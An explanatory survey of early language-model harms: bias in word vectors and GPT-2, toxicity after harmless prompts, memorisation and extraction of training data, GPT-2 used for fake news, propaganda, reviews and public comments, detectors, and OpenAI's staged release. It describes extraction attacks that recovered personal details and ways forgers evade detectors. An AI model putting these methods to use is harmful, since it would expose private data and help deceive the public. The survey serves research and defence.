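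Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and found every human association they looked for. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41), and male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (1.81). They also tested names from an earlier experiment in which researchers sent employers CVs that were identical except for the name. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview, and those names were also closer to pleasant words in the vectors.

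The values of $d$ in this test are not comparable to those psychologists report for human subjects, because the "subjects" here are words. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

The vectors also contained accurate information. Across 50 occupations, the association of a job title with female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in that job in the United States. Removing these associations would therefore also remove information about the world. In an earlier version of the paper, titled *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) argued that prejudice differs from other learned associations only in its bad consequences. They concluded that no algorithm could remove it without knowledge of the society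 concerned. Bolukbasi and colleagues were more hopeful, but their method also relied on people to decide which words should be neutral.

The 2016 version gives an example of bias that accuracy would not justify. A simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant their words are would score a sentence higher if an actor had a European American name, although the name has no bearing on the film.

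These tests did not show how much of this bias would appear in the text a model generated. Henderson and colleagues had found that using word vectors with less gender bias barely changed what a language model wrote after job titles. So researchers had to test a model's writing to learn how it described people.

### Stereotypes in GPT-2's writing

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, tested the smallest GPT-2 and the language model that Google had trained on news in 2016. They gave both models sentence openings about a woman, a man, a Black person, a White person, a gay person or a straight person. Five openings were about occupations, such as "The woman worked as", and five were about respect, such as "The man was known for". For each group, they collected 500 continuations about occupations and 500 about respect.

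In the paper's examples, which came from a larger GPT-2, the Black man worked as "a pimp for 15 years", while the White man was a police officer, a judge, a prosecutor and the president of the United States.

Existing software for measuring sentiment, the overall positive or negative tone of a text, missed some of this. Two popular programs gave a neutral rating to a sentence about working as a pimp for 15 years. Sheng and colleagues therefore defined "regard" as how a sentence makes readers think of the group it describes. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but shows positive regard for XYZ. Three people labelled each of 360 sentences for both sentiment and regard, with the group's name hidden so that it could not influence them. The two labels correlated closely in sentences about respect (0.95) but less closely in those about occupations (0.70).

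The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on 212 of these sentences to label the thousands that people had not read. The labels showed more negative regard for Black people than for White people, and for gay people than for straight people, in both contexts. Women fared worse than men in sentences about occupations, where "prostitute" appeared frequently, but better in sentences about respect. Google's model showed less bias overall than GPT-2, but the two differed in both design and training text, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. The classifier was right about 79 per cent of the time on a test of only 30 sentences, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.

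OpenAI ran its own tests on the two largest versions of GPT-2. For *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues read at least 100 continuations of each of several prompts. The model usually described "the criminal" as a man. It described "the victim" as a man slightly more often than as a woman, but male victims tended to be shot, beaten or stabbed, while female victims tended to suffer sexual or domestic violence. It most often described a criminal suspect as "white" or "black". It mostly continued "God is" with Christian text, and sometimes with references to Nietzsche or the video game *World of Warcraft*.

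Solaiman and colleagues compared these results with American statistics. Men made up 73 per cent of arrests in 2017. Black people made up 27 per cent of arrests but 13 per cent of the population. The researchers suggested that the model's description of suspects could reflect skewed news reports, the state of criminal justice and perceptions of who is guilty. Arrest figures depend on whom the police choose to arrest, so a model could match them and still give an unfair picture of who commits crimes.

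They also gave GPT-2 a Bangla sentence meaning "Every day I eat two bananas". It mostly replied in unrelated English or in strings of Bangla characters that did not form words. The largest model wrote Bangla and related languages more often than the next largest, but still made no sense. OpenAI had filtered out training documents that were less than half English, which made these failures predictable. Hovy and Spruit had called this kind of harm exclusion.

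Solaiman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in bias between the 774-million-parameter model and the full one, except on language. This is weak evidence that size did not affect bias, because in a sample of 100, a share near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The test could easily have missed a moderate difference. They called the work preliminary and wrote that the field had no standard methods for analysing bias and "no unbiased researchers".

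*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) is a larger, standardised test covering gender, profession, race and religion. Each item gives the model three options: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it, and one that makes no sense (Öztürk et al., 2023, *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?*). In an invented example, the options for describing a nurse might be "gentle", "rough" and "fish". The test includes the third option because a model that chose words at random would show no stereotypes but would also be useless. It scores a model on how often it chooses the stereotype and how often it chooses a meaningful option.

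Nadeem and colleagues found strong stereotypes in GPT-2, BERT and two other popular models. Their test, StereoSet, does not show where in a model the stereotypes arise or how to remove them. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) still describes StereoSet as foundational, and treats both as questions for later studies.

### Abuse after harmless prompts

A prompt can get an offensive reply without mentioning any group. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, measured this in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, cut each in half, and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt.

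Gehman and colleagues scored the text with Perspective, a widely used commercial program that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. They counted a text as toxic if it scored at least 0.5, which made about 22,000 of their prompts toxic and about 77,000 not toxic.

RealToxicityPrompts tested the original GPT, the smallest version of GPT-2, the full-size GPT-3, and CTRL, a model from the software company Salesforce whose users can choose a style of writing. The paper tested CTRL in the styles of ordinary web pages and Wikipedia, and counted these as two models. Each model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. The paper took the highest toxicity score for each prompt and averaged these scores over all prompts to get the expected maximum toxicity. It also reported the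 share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation.

Suppose there were only two prompts and five continuations of each, with these invented scores.

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest score | Any toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.62, 0.04 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Second | 0.12, 0.07, 0.30, 0.09, 0.11 | 0.30 | No |

The highest toxicity scores for the two prompts are 0.62 and 0.30, so the expected maximum toxicity is their average, 0.46. Half the prompts produced something toxic. The average of all ten scores is 0.16. Gehman and colleagues measured the worst of several attempts, which is sensible for a product that many people will use many times.

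After harmless prompts, the smallest GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51, and 48 per cent of these prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. After toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 88 per cent. GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many parameters, but its percentages were almost the same, at 50 for harmless prompts and 87 for toxic ones. Across all five models, between 44 and 60 per cent of harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. The models also produced toxic text without a prompt. The highest toxicity score among 100 unprompted samples from GPT-2 averaged 0.65.

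The 48 per cent figure is the chance that GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts at a harmless prompt, so the share of all its continuations that were toxic could be much lower. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, a share of about 2.6 per cent would be enough to produce that figure. If some prompts were riskier than others, the share would be higher.

These harmless prompts were not typical either. Gehman and colleagues chose equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so half the original sentences were toxic. Their figures imply that more than a third of the harmless prompts were the first halves of toxic sentences. Some of the most problematic prompts contained an opening quotation mark or ended in a phrase such as "full of", which made an insult a likely continuation. On 1,225 prompts, each of the five models produced at least one continuation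 that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity. Deliberately constructed inputs could also provoke abuse.

To find the source of the problem, Gehman and colleagues scored GPT-2's training text for toxicity. They rated 4.3 per cent of the documents as toxic, or about 340,000 out of 8 million. The figure for the public imitation of that text was 2.1 per cent, even though only OpenAI had excluded pages from a list of offensive Reddit communities. Reddit users' votes had determined which pages were included, and some of those users evidently liked abusive text. At least 63,000 of GPT-2's training documents had also appeared in communities that Reddit had banned or restricted.

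The models' own results also suggest that training text matters. When set to write like Wikipedia, CTRL was much less toxic without a prompt. But that setting lowered the share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic continuation only from 50 to 44 per cent. *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on a later and much larger model, also found that even prompts with low toxicity were very likely to lead to some toxic continuation. It warned that one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be too many for most applications.

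### Remedies and biased scorers

Gehman and colleagues tried several ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. The simplest was to ban a list of swear words and slurs. Another made tokens associated with harmless text more likely. They also trained GPT-2 further, either on non-toxic documents alone or on documents labelled toxic or non-toxic. With the model trained on labelled documents, they then put the non-toxic label before each prompt. Finally, they tried PPLM ("plug and play language model"), in which a separate toxicity classifier adjusts GPT-2's internal calculations as it writes.

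The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. The column without a prompt shows the chance that a batch contains at least one toxic sample.

| Method | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 33% | 88% | 48% |
| Non-toxic label | 26% | 84% | 44% |
| List of banned words | 27% | 81% | 43% |
| Boost for harmless tokens | 31% | 80% | 39% |
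| Further training on non-toxic text | 9% | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM | 5% | 49% | 17% |

Banning a list of words achieved little, probably because a sentence can be abusive without containing any of them. Further training on non-toxic text worked much better, but almost a quarter of harmless prompts still led to toxic output. Gehman and colleagues wondered whether a model could ever fully forget what it had learned from toxic text. When they instead trained GPT-2 further on toxic documents, the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic output rose to 77 per cent.

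PPLM's lead is uncertain because the method had fewer chances to produce a toxic continuation. It took 14 seconds to write a continuation instead of 0.2, so Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 per prompt instead of 25. A rate of 17 per cent over 10 attempts could correspond to as much as 37 per cent over 25, which would be worse than the rate for further training.

A more basic objection is that any bias in the toxicity scorer also biases the measurements that depend on it. Earlier studies had found that toxicity detectors overestimate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. This happens partly because the detectors rely too much on individual words. They may also miss insults that use polite language.

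Gehman and colleagues acknowledged this and compared the scorer's judgements with their own. They agreed with it on 88 of 100 web documents, but on only 80 of 100 texts written by GPT-2. They also counted swear words separately, and checked that the scorer's racial bias did not depend on which model had written the text. These checks give more support to the comparison between models than to any single percentage.

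The tests are less useful for judging remedies, because Gehman and colleagues chose the non-toxic training documents with the same scorer that they later used to judge the result. If the scorer wrongly rates sentences about gay people as toxic, a model trained on the documents it selects could improve its score partly by writing about gay people less. Gehman and colleagues warned that removing all the training text the scorer rates as toxic could remove text by African American authors, and that a model trained on the rest might work less well for people who write like them.

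### Measuring memorisation

A model can also cause harm by repeating its training text too accurately. Companies were starting to train models on private messages, so they needed to know whether one user's secrets could appear in another user's suggestions. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to test this.

They put a random secret, which they called a canary, into the training text. One example was "The random number is 281265017". After training, they compared the probability that the model gave this sentence with the probability of the same sentence with every other nine-digit number. If the model has learned nothing about the secret, it should fall at a random place in that ranking. The exposure of a secret $s$ is

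$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s)$$

where $|R|$ is the number of possible secrets and rank 1 is the most probable. Suppose there are 1,024 possible secrets. If the real one ranks first, its exposure is $10 - 0 = 10$. If it ranks fourth, the exposure is $10 - 2 = 8$. If it falls in the middle, at 512, the exposure is $10 - 9 = 1$, and if it comes last it is 0. Each extra point halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model would need.

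In the example with nine-digit numbers, there are a billion possibilities, so the maximum exposure is about 30, which the canary reached by ranking first. The model gave it about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked number, which differed by one digit. A user who let the model continue from "The random number is" would still not have found the secret, because the most likely first digit was 0 and the canary began with a different digit. Exposure can therefore detect a risk that ordinary use would not reveal.

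In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues hid one made-up social security number in five megabytes of financial news. They trained a network on this text with about 600,000 parameters, far too few to store all of it. When they typed the words leading up to the number and its first few digits, the network filled in the remaining digits.

This result challenged the common explanation that memorisation comes from overfitting, in which a model trains for so long that it gets better on its training text but worse on new text. Carlini and colleagues stopped training before that point and still found memorisation. In one test, exposure was highest when the model performed best on new text, so stopping earlier to reduce it would have made the model perform worse.

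They also tested Smart Compose, a Google tool that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on messages from millions of users. They inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times into a billion training sequences. Canaries that appeared once showed no sign of memorisation. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only about 10, too low for their best methods to recover the secret. Google could use such results to limit how much the model learned from any small group of users.

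Differentially private training was the only method that eliminated the problem in their experiments. It limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise, so the finished model reveals very little about any one example. It also made the models somewhat less useful.

### Training text recovered from GPT-2

Henderson and colleagues had also planted their secrets, so sceptics could doubt that a large model trained on real text would have the same problem. GPT-2 seemed unlikely to have it, because OpenAI had removed duplicate documents from its training text and the model's prediction error was only about 10 per cent lower on that text than on new text. Many people concluded that such models copied almost nothing from any single document.

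In December 2020, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), including researchers from Google and OpenAI, showed that GPT-2 could reproduce passages from its training text. The team generated 600,000 samples from the model and used automatic measures to pick out 1,800 that might be memorised. OpenAI checked these against the training text, and 604 of them, a third, were distinct memorised passages. With the best combination of methods, 67 per cent of the candidates were memorised.

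Most of the passages were text that many websites repeat, such as news, error logs and licence terms. But 46 passages that were not news contained people's names, and 32 passages contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all of them correct. Another gave the usernames of six people in a chat that appeared in only one training document.

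All of this text had been public, but the researchers argued that people could still suffer harm. The person whose address they found had published it as the contact for a software project, and a model might reveal it in an unrelated context. Some of the memorised text had since disappeared from the web pages GPT-2 had learned from. The model could also combine true details into a false statement. In one sample it described a real murder from 2013 and attributed it to a victim of the 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando.

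The figure of 604 is a poor measure of how often GPT-2 copies, since the researchers had searched for suspicious samples. They also believed they had found only a small part of what the model had memorised, because so much depended on the prompt. GPT-2 gave the first 25 digits of pi correctly when prompted with "3.14159", and the first 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159". The team extended one passage of computer code to 1,450 lines. For almost all the code they recovered, they could not get GPT-2 to reproduce the notice giving its author and licence terms.

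One web page in the training text contained many links to Reddit discussions, some repeated hundreds of times, which let researchers test how repetition and model size affected memorisation. The full GPT-2 reproduced all ten tested links that appeared 33 times or more, and none of the three that appeared 17 times or fewer. The 345-million-parameter version reproduced four links, or eight when the researchers supplied the first few characters of the link's random code. The smallest version reproduced none, or one with the same help.

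OpenAI's removal of duplicate documents could not prevent this memorisation, because all the repetitions were on one page. Carlini and colleagues recommended removing repeated text more carefully, which would reduce memorisation but not stop every attack. Differentially private training offered a stronger guarantee, but it took longer and usually produced a worse model. The developers of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not used it.

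Larger models predicted text better but also memorised more of it, so the problem was likely to grow. Memorised text could also appear without an attacker, and the team found at least one such passage among the 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to show what GPT-3 could do. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) repeated the tests on a larger scale and reported a memorisation rate of 0.135 per cent for the full GPT-2 and 0.294 per cent for a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters.

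## How useful were the models to deceivers, and could their text be detected?

GPT-2's output was too uneven for a forger to publish all of it, but a forger could generate a batch of texts and keep the best. In most of the deception experiments of 2019 and 2020, a person selected texts this way at some stage. The results depend heavily on how much sorting the researchers did, how long the texts were, and whether readers were asked to judge a text's believability or to identify whether a machine had written it.

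### News stories

In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) tested whether readers would believe news stories written by GPT-2. Kreps was a government professor at Cornell, and Brundage worked at OpenAI, which gave the project early access to the larger models.

The first experiment used a New York Times report on the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. The researchers gave GPT-2 the first one or two sentences, had it write the rest, and kept the best few from each batch of 20 or 25 outputs. Between July and September 2019, about 1,500 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each read one story and rated it from "very credible" to "not at all credible". Solaiman and colleagues report that readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66 per cent of the time. The figure for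 the two larger models was about 75 per cent, statistically similar to that for the real article. One story by the 774-million-parameter model scored higher than the Times article. In August 2019 OpenAI reported a wider gap in one group of readers, with 72 per cent for GPT-2 and 83 per cent for the newspaper.

Some obvious errors got through the sorting. The researchers wanted to exclude stories with bad grammar, wrong facts or sudden changes of subject, such as one that drifted from "Kimi Jong Un" to Easter cake. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) gives two more examples of obvious errors. In one story a congressman chairs a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee" that does not exist, and another explains "DPRK" as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. But the appendix also includes both stories among the texts that readers saw, so the smaller model got its 66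 per cent despite these errors. Every story also began with genuine sentences from the Times, which may have made the rest more believable.

Kreps and McCain then tested the models without a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, and a short program deleted advertisements, newsletter prompts and unfinished last sentences without discarding any story. In October 2019, about 200 people per model each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 from the smallest model to the largest. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant. Answering "somewhat" to all three questions would give a score of 7, so even unsorted stories came close to that. Nobody in this round read the original article, so the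 results compare the models only with each other.

Readers' comments help to explain the high scores. Many could not follow the story's logic. Others noticed errors or missing sources but still found the story plausible. One reader objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written the story. However, the survey had asked about credibility, so readers who did not expect machine-written text had little reason to consider the possibility.

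Believing a story did not mean being persuaded by it. In another experiment, 1,506 people read about a caravan of Central American migrants, either in a story from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press or Fox News, or in GPT-2's continuation of the story's first sentence. Some of the GPT-2 versions carried a warning that they might be false. Kreps and colleagues found that party allegiance affected how credible people found a story, but reading it did little to change their views on policy. Republicans supported a border wall and Democrats opposed it regardless of which version they had read.

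Kreps and McCain did not find this very reassuring. In *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, published by Brookings, they pointed out that Russian propagandists in 2016 had tried to entrench existing opinions. They also worried that a flood of dubious stories would make citizens stop listening altogether. A survey in which each person reads one story cannot test either effect.

### Propaganda

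GPT-2 could continue a news story but gave its user little control over where the story went. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model that gave users this control, to study the threat of machine-written fake news. The team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, trained it on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 websites. Its largest version had the same design and size as the full GPT-2. Grover treated an article's web domain, date, authors, headline and body as separate fields, and could generate any of them from the others. A user could enter the New York Times's domain and the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", get an article in the paper's style, and then have Grover invent an author and improve the headline.

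The researchers also took the headlines and other details of articles from known propaganda sites and had Grover write new articles to match. Three people rated each article, with 100 articles in each category. The average trustworthiness score rose from 2.19 out of 3 for the original propaganda to 2.42 for Grover's version. Raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which depends largely on style. Grover had learned its style from sites that Google News indexed, so it could make propaganda read like conventional news. Real news still scored higher than Grover's imitations of it.

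Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. In their contribution to the report by Solaiman and colleagues, they found that the models quickly learned each ideology's vocabulary and usually produced text consistent with its positions. Software that grouped the outputs by topic separated them largely by ideology. In one lapse, the white supremacist model produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because a manifesto in its training text had quoted such arguments in order to rebut them.

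These tests measured whether the text was consistent, not whether it would recruit anyone. Extremists also had plenty of human-written propaganda. The Middlebury results show that a small, specialised collection of text could change what GPT-2 argued for, even after its general training on web pages.

### Reviews and public comments

Shorter texts, such as reviews, gave the models less room for mistakes. *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks*, the 2017 study of fake restaurant reviews, had needed a network built for the purpose, but by 2019 a forger could start from a free general model. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Amazon and Yelp reviews. It then prompted the model with a real review, generated 20 new ones, and used a BERT classifier to discard those with the wrong sentiment. Before this filtering, about two-thirds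 of the generated reviews kept the sentiment of the original.

Eighty volunteers rated the reviews for fluency on a scale from 1 to 5. The fake Amazon reviews averaged 3.23 and the real ones 2.95, while the fake Yelp reviews averaged 3.30 and the real ones 3.49. The volunteers also tried to pick the one real review from sets of four. They succeeded 26 per cent of the time for Amazon and 28 per cent for Yelp, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The test used only the first three sentences of each review, which helped the model because GPT-2's text tended to become less coherent as it went on.

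Max Weiss tried a similar method on a government website. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), Weiss, a 21-year-old undergraduate, had noticed how much advocacy groups valued federal agencies' public comment periods and how easily a program could flood those periods with comments. In October 2019, the agency that runs Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, was taking comments on Idaho's plan to make some recipients report that they were working.

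*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Weiss fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 18,896 earlier comments about similar plans in 17 states, after replacing the names of places and governors with Idaho's. The model produced 179,034 comments. He read 2,082 of them and kept the best 1,001, which an old laptop submitted over four days. They made up 55 per cent of the 1,810 comments that the agency received. Some were supposedly from people with relevant experience, such as a social worker with more than 35 years in the job. Afterwards he told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

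To test whether people could spot the machine-written comments, Weiss recruited 198 survey takers and kept the 108 who could recognise blatantly bad machine text. Each judged 20 comments from a pool that was half machine-written. They were right 49.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The result applies to comments of under 500 characters that Weiss had already sorted. The sorting was quick, but he rejected about half of what he read.

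Campaigns could already produce public comments in bulk without an advanced language model. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received 22 million comments. One analysis attributed 96 per cent of them to campaigns that swapped synonyms in and out of fixed sentences. Analysts could identify those campaigns afterwards because the comments shared templates. GPT-2 added little to the number of comments a campaign could produce, but it removed the repeated wording that made such campaigns identifiable.

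### How the detectors worked

The simplest detector OpenAI tested used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, giving more weight to those that were frequent in a text but rare elsewhere. It learned from examples which of these were signs of GPT-2's writing. Half the test texts were real web pages, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Solaiman and colleagues report that the detector was right 88 per cent of the time on the smallest GPT-2 model and 74 per cent on the largest. The larger model evidently imitated the word frequencies of human writing more closely.

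Another detector needs no training examples. It uses GPT-2 to calculate how probable a text is, and flags the text if that probability is above a chosen threshold. On text that GPT-2 had written with top-k sampling ($k = 40$), it was right 83 to 85 per cent of the time. The word-based detector was right 93 to 97 per cent of the time on the same kind of text.

OpenAI got its best detection results by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a Facebook model similar to BERT, on labelled samples of GPT-2's output and real web pages. This detector recognised text from the full GPT-2 with about 95 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy passed 90 per cent only when the text reached about 100 tokens, or 70 English words, which is longer than most tweets and many reviews.

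GLTR, a tool by Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, left people to decide whether a text was synthetic. It runs the text through a language model and colours each word according to whether it was among the model's 10, 100 or 1,000 most likely choices at that point. People use an unlikely word now and then, so a page coloured almost entirely for likely words is suspicious. According to Solaiman and colleagues, untrained readers could identify synthetic text 54 per cent of the time without GLTR and 72 per cent with it. The tool was better at exposing synthetic text than at confirming that a person had written a text, because people also write predictable sentences.

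Practice also helped. The same report describes a study in which crowd workers did about as well as chance, while university students who had first gone through several examples as a group did much better. The poor scores in Weiss's survey and the review test may therefore be partly due to inexperience.

### Why sampling and fine-tuning mattered

A detector often picks up the sampling method as much as the model that wrote the text. Nucleus sampling excludes the tail of unlikely tokens that can make text sampled from the full distribution incoherent, but the absence of those tokens is also detectable.

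Zellers and colleagues explain the trace with a short calculation. Suppose nucleus sampling keeps the set of tokens that holds a share $p$ of the probability. If the model describes human writing well, each token that a person writes falls inside that set with probability $p$, so the chance that a human text of $n$ tokens never leaves it is

$$p^n$$

For $p = 0.96$, that is about 1.7 per cent for a text of 100 tokens and 0.03 per cent for 200. Every text from nucleus sampling stays inside the set, so a long text that never leaves it probably came from a machine. The detector has to identify where the tail begins, which may be why Grover detected its own articles so well. Detection was hardest when $p$ was between roughly 0.94 and 0.98, where the sampling removed most of the odd words without leaving too obvious a gap.

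OpenAI's tests of the RoBERTa detector show how much this mattered. The table gives the accuracy of two detectors on text from the full GPT-2. They were trained on different samples of that model's text.

| Sampling in the detector's training text | Tested on the full distribution | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k ($k = 40$) | 50% | 99% | 73% |
| Nucleus | 94% | 96% | 96% |

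The first detector was nearly perfect on the kind of text it was trained on, but a forger could have reduced its accuracy to chance by changing one sampling setting. Training on nucleus samples largely solved that problem. Training on a larger model's text also helped a detector recognise text from smaller models, but detectors trained on a smaller model's text did not work well on larger models. Anyone with access only to the smaller versions would therefore have struggled to build a detector for the larger ones.

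Top-k sampling produced the text that people found hardest to detect, because it contained few strange words. Software detected this text most easily, so a forger who wanted to fool both people and software had to compromise.

Text from fine-tuned models was harder to detect. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a detector built for the original model fell to 76 per cent. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover missed most of the text from their extremist models. In the study of fake reviews, Grover had an equal error rate of 43.6 per cent on Amazon reviews. This is the error rate when a detector is set to miss the same share of fake texts as it wrongly flags of real ones, and guessing gives 50 per cent. OpenAI's detector did better, at 20.9 per cent, but a combination of three detectors still had an error rate of 22.5 per cent across the two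 review sites studied.

Solaiman and colleagues report a very different result from the same study, saying that Grover detected the Amazon reviews with 97 per cent accuracy. The two documents cite each other, so the figures may come from different versions. It is safer to rely on the published error rates, which are consistent with the other results on fine-tuned models.

### Why most alarms can be false

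An accuracy of 95 per cent sounds high, but its value depends on how much of the text is synthetic. Suppose a website receives a million texts and 1 per cent of them, 10,000, come from a machine. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of text catches 9,500 of these. It also flags 5 per cent of the 990,000 human texts, which is 49,500. The chance that a flagged text is synthetic is then

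$$\frac{9{,}500}{9{,}500 + 49{,}500} \approx 0.16$$

Five out of six alarms accuse a human author. The next table repeats the calculation for better detectors.

| Accuracy on both kinds of text | Synthetic texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

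This is why OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. The problem did not show in laboratory tests because half of their texts were synthetic, and at that share 95 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. In Weiss's experiment, where 55 per cent of the comments came from his program, the figure would have been 96 per cent. A detector is therefore more useful where fake comments are common than where a fake review appears only occasionally.

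A detector that misses much machine-written text can still be useful if it rarely flags human text. The Middlebury researchers pointed out that Grover recognised almost all human text correctly even when it caught few of their fakes. Suppose a detector flags 2 per cent of machine-written posts and 0.1 per cent of human ones. A single flag would prove little, but an account with 1,000 machine-written posts would collect about 20 flags, while a human account of the same size would collect about one. An investigator could reasonably suspect the first account without knowing which of its posts were fake.

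Websites also have evidence that does not depend on wording. Solaiman and colleagues suggested looking at how long someone took to write a text, how many accounts share an internet address and how the accounts are connected. Weiss sent 897 comments from one address before the website began to block it. He recommended CAPTCHAs, puzzles designed to keep out automated visitors. These measures work equally well however convincing the text is, but a patient attacker can hire people or spread the work over many addresses.

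### Would releasing a generator help defenders?

Zellers and colleagues found that Grover could distinguish its own articles from real news with 92 per cent accuracy, while the best of the other detectors managed 73 per cent. They argued from this that if developers kept such models private, the public would have little defence when someone else built one. They put the cost of building Grover at about $35,000, including the collection of its training text, so a well-funded propagandist could build a similar model without waiting for a release.

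Part of Grover's lead came from its size. The largest Grover had 1.5 billion parameters, and none of its rivals had more than 355 million. When Zellers and colleagues used a Grover of that smaller size to detect articles by the largest one, its lead was much narrower but still clear, with an accuracy of 79.5 per cent compared with 70.1 per cent for a GPT-2 of the same size.

OpenAI found instead that RoBERTa, which has a different design and does not normally write text, detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 of equal size did. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that releasing a generator had benefits for defence, but replied that "releasing models enables misuse itself and defenses are not impenetrable". When OpenAI published its RoBERTa detector in November 2019, it acknowledged that this would also help adversaries avoid detection. They could generate many texts, run them through the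 detector and use only those that passed.

The experiments by Zellers and colleagues best support a narrower point, that defenders need examples of a model's output. A detector trained on only a few dozen or a few hundred articles from the largest Grover did little better than chance. Adding several thousand articles by a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to around 78 per cent. But a developer can supply examples without releasing the model. OpenAI did this in May 2019, when it published a large collection of outputs from all four sizes of GPT-2 while still withholding the two largest models. To study how a forger might fine-tune the model, however, defenders need the model itself or controlled access to it. That access matters because fine-tuning made the detectors much less accurate, which is also the strongest reason to worry about giving forgers the same access.

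In 2019 OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models grew, and the results of its next public detector supported this. The detector, released in January 2023 for newer models, caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. If 1 per cent of the texts it checked had been AI-written, fewer than 3 in 100 of its flags would have been correct. OpenAI withdrew it within six months because of its low accuracy. By 2025 results were better for longer texts. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked five people who often used language models for writing, and so had experience that the crowd workers of 2019 lacked, to judge 300 articles. The group's majority vote was wrong about only one. Short reviews and comments contain far fewer clues, and in 2026 a flag on a single short text is still weak evidence unless the detector almost never flags human text.

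## Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-2, and what happened in the next nine months?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published the smallest of its four versions, together with a paper and the code for sampling text from the model. It withheld the three larger versions, the training text and the training code, although AI researchers usually put such things online with their papers. OpenAI published the full model on 5 November, after nearly nine months of tests and negotiations, during which several groups built their own copies.

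### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI said it held back GPT-2 mainly because people could misuse it to write fake news, impersonate others, produce abusive or faked social media posts, and generate spam and phishing messages. It argued that text generators, together with tools for forging images, audio and video, were making disinformation cheaper to produce. In a footnote, it suggested that politicians consider penalties for misusing such systems.

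OpenAI called its decision to hold back GPT-2 an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish the result, and hoped only to limit how many organisations could do so at first, giving AI researchers time to discuss the consequences. It also wanted them to debate when to withhold work, as people in biotechnology and computer security had long done. OpenAI therefore held GPT-2 back partly because of the model's own risks and partly to set a precedent, and the second reason could hold even if GPT-2 proved harmless.

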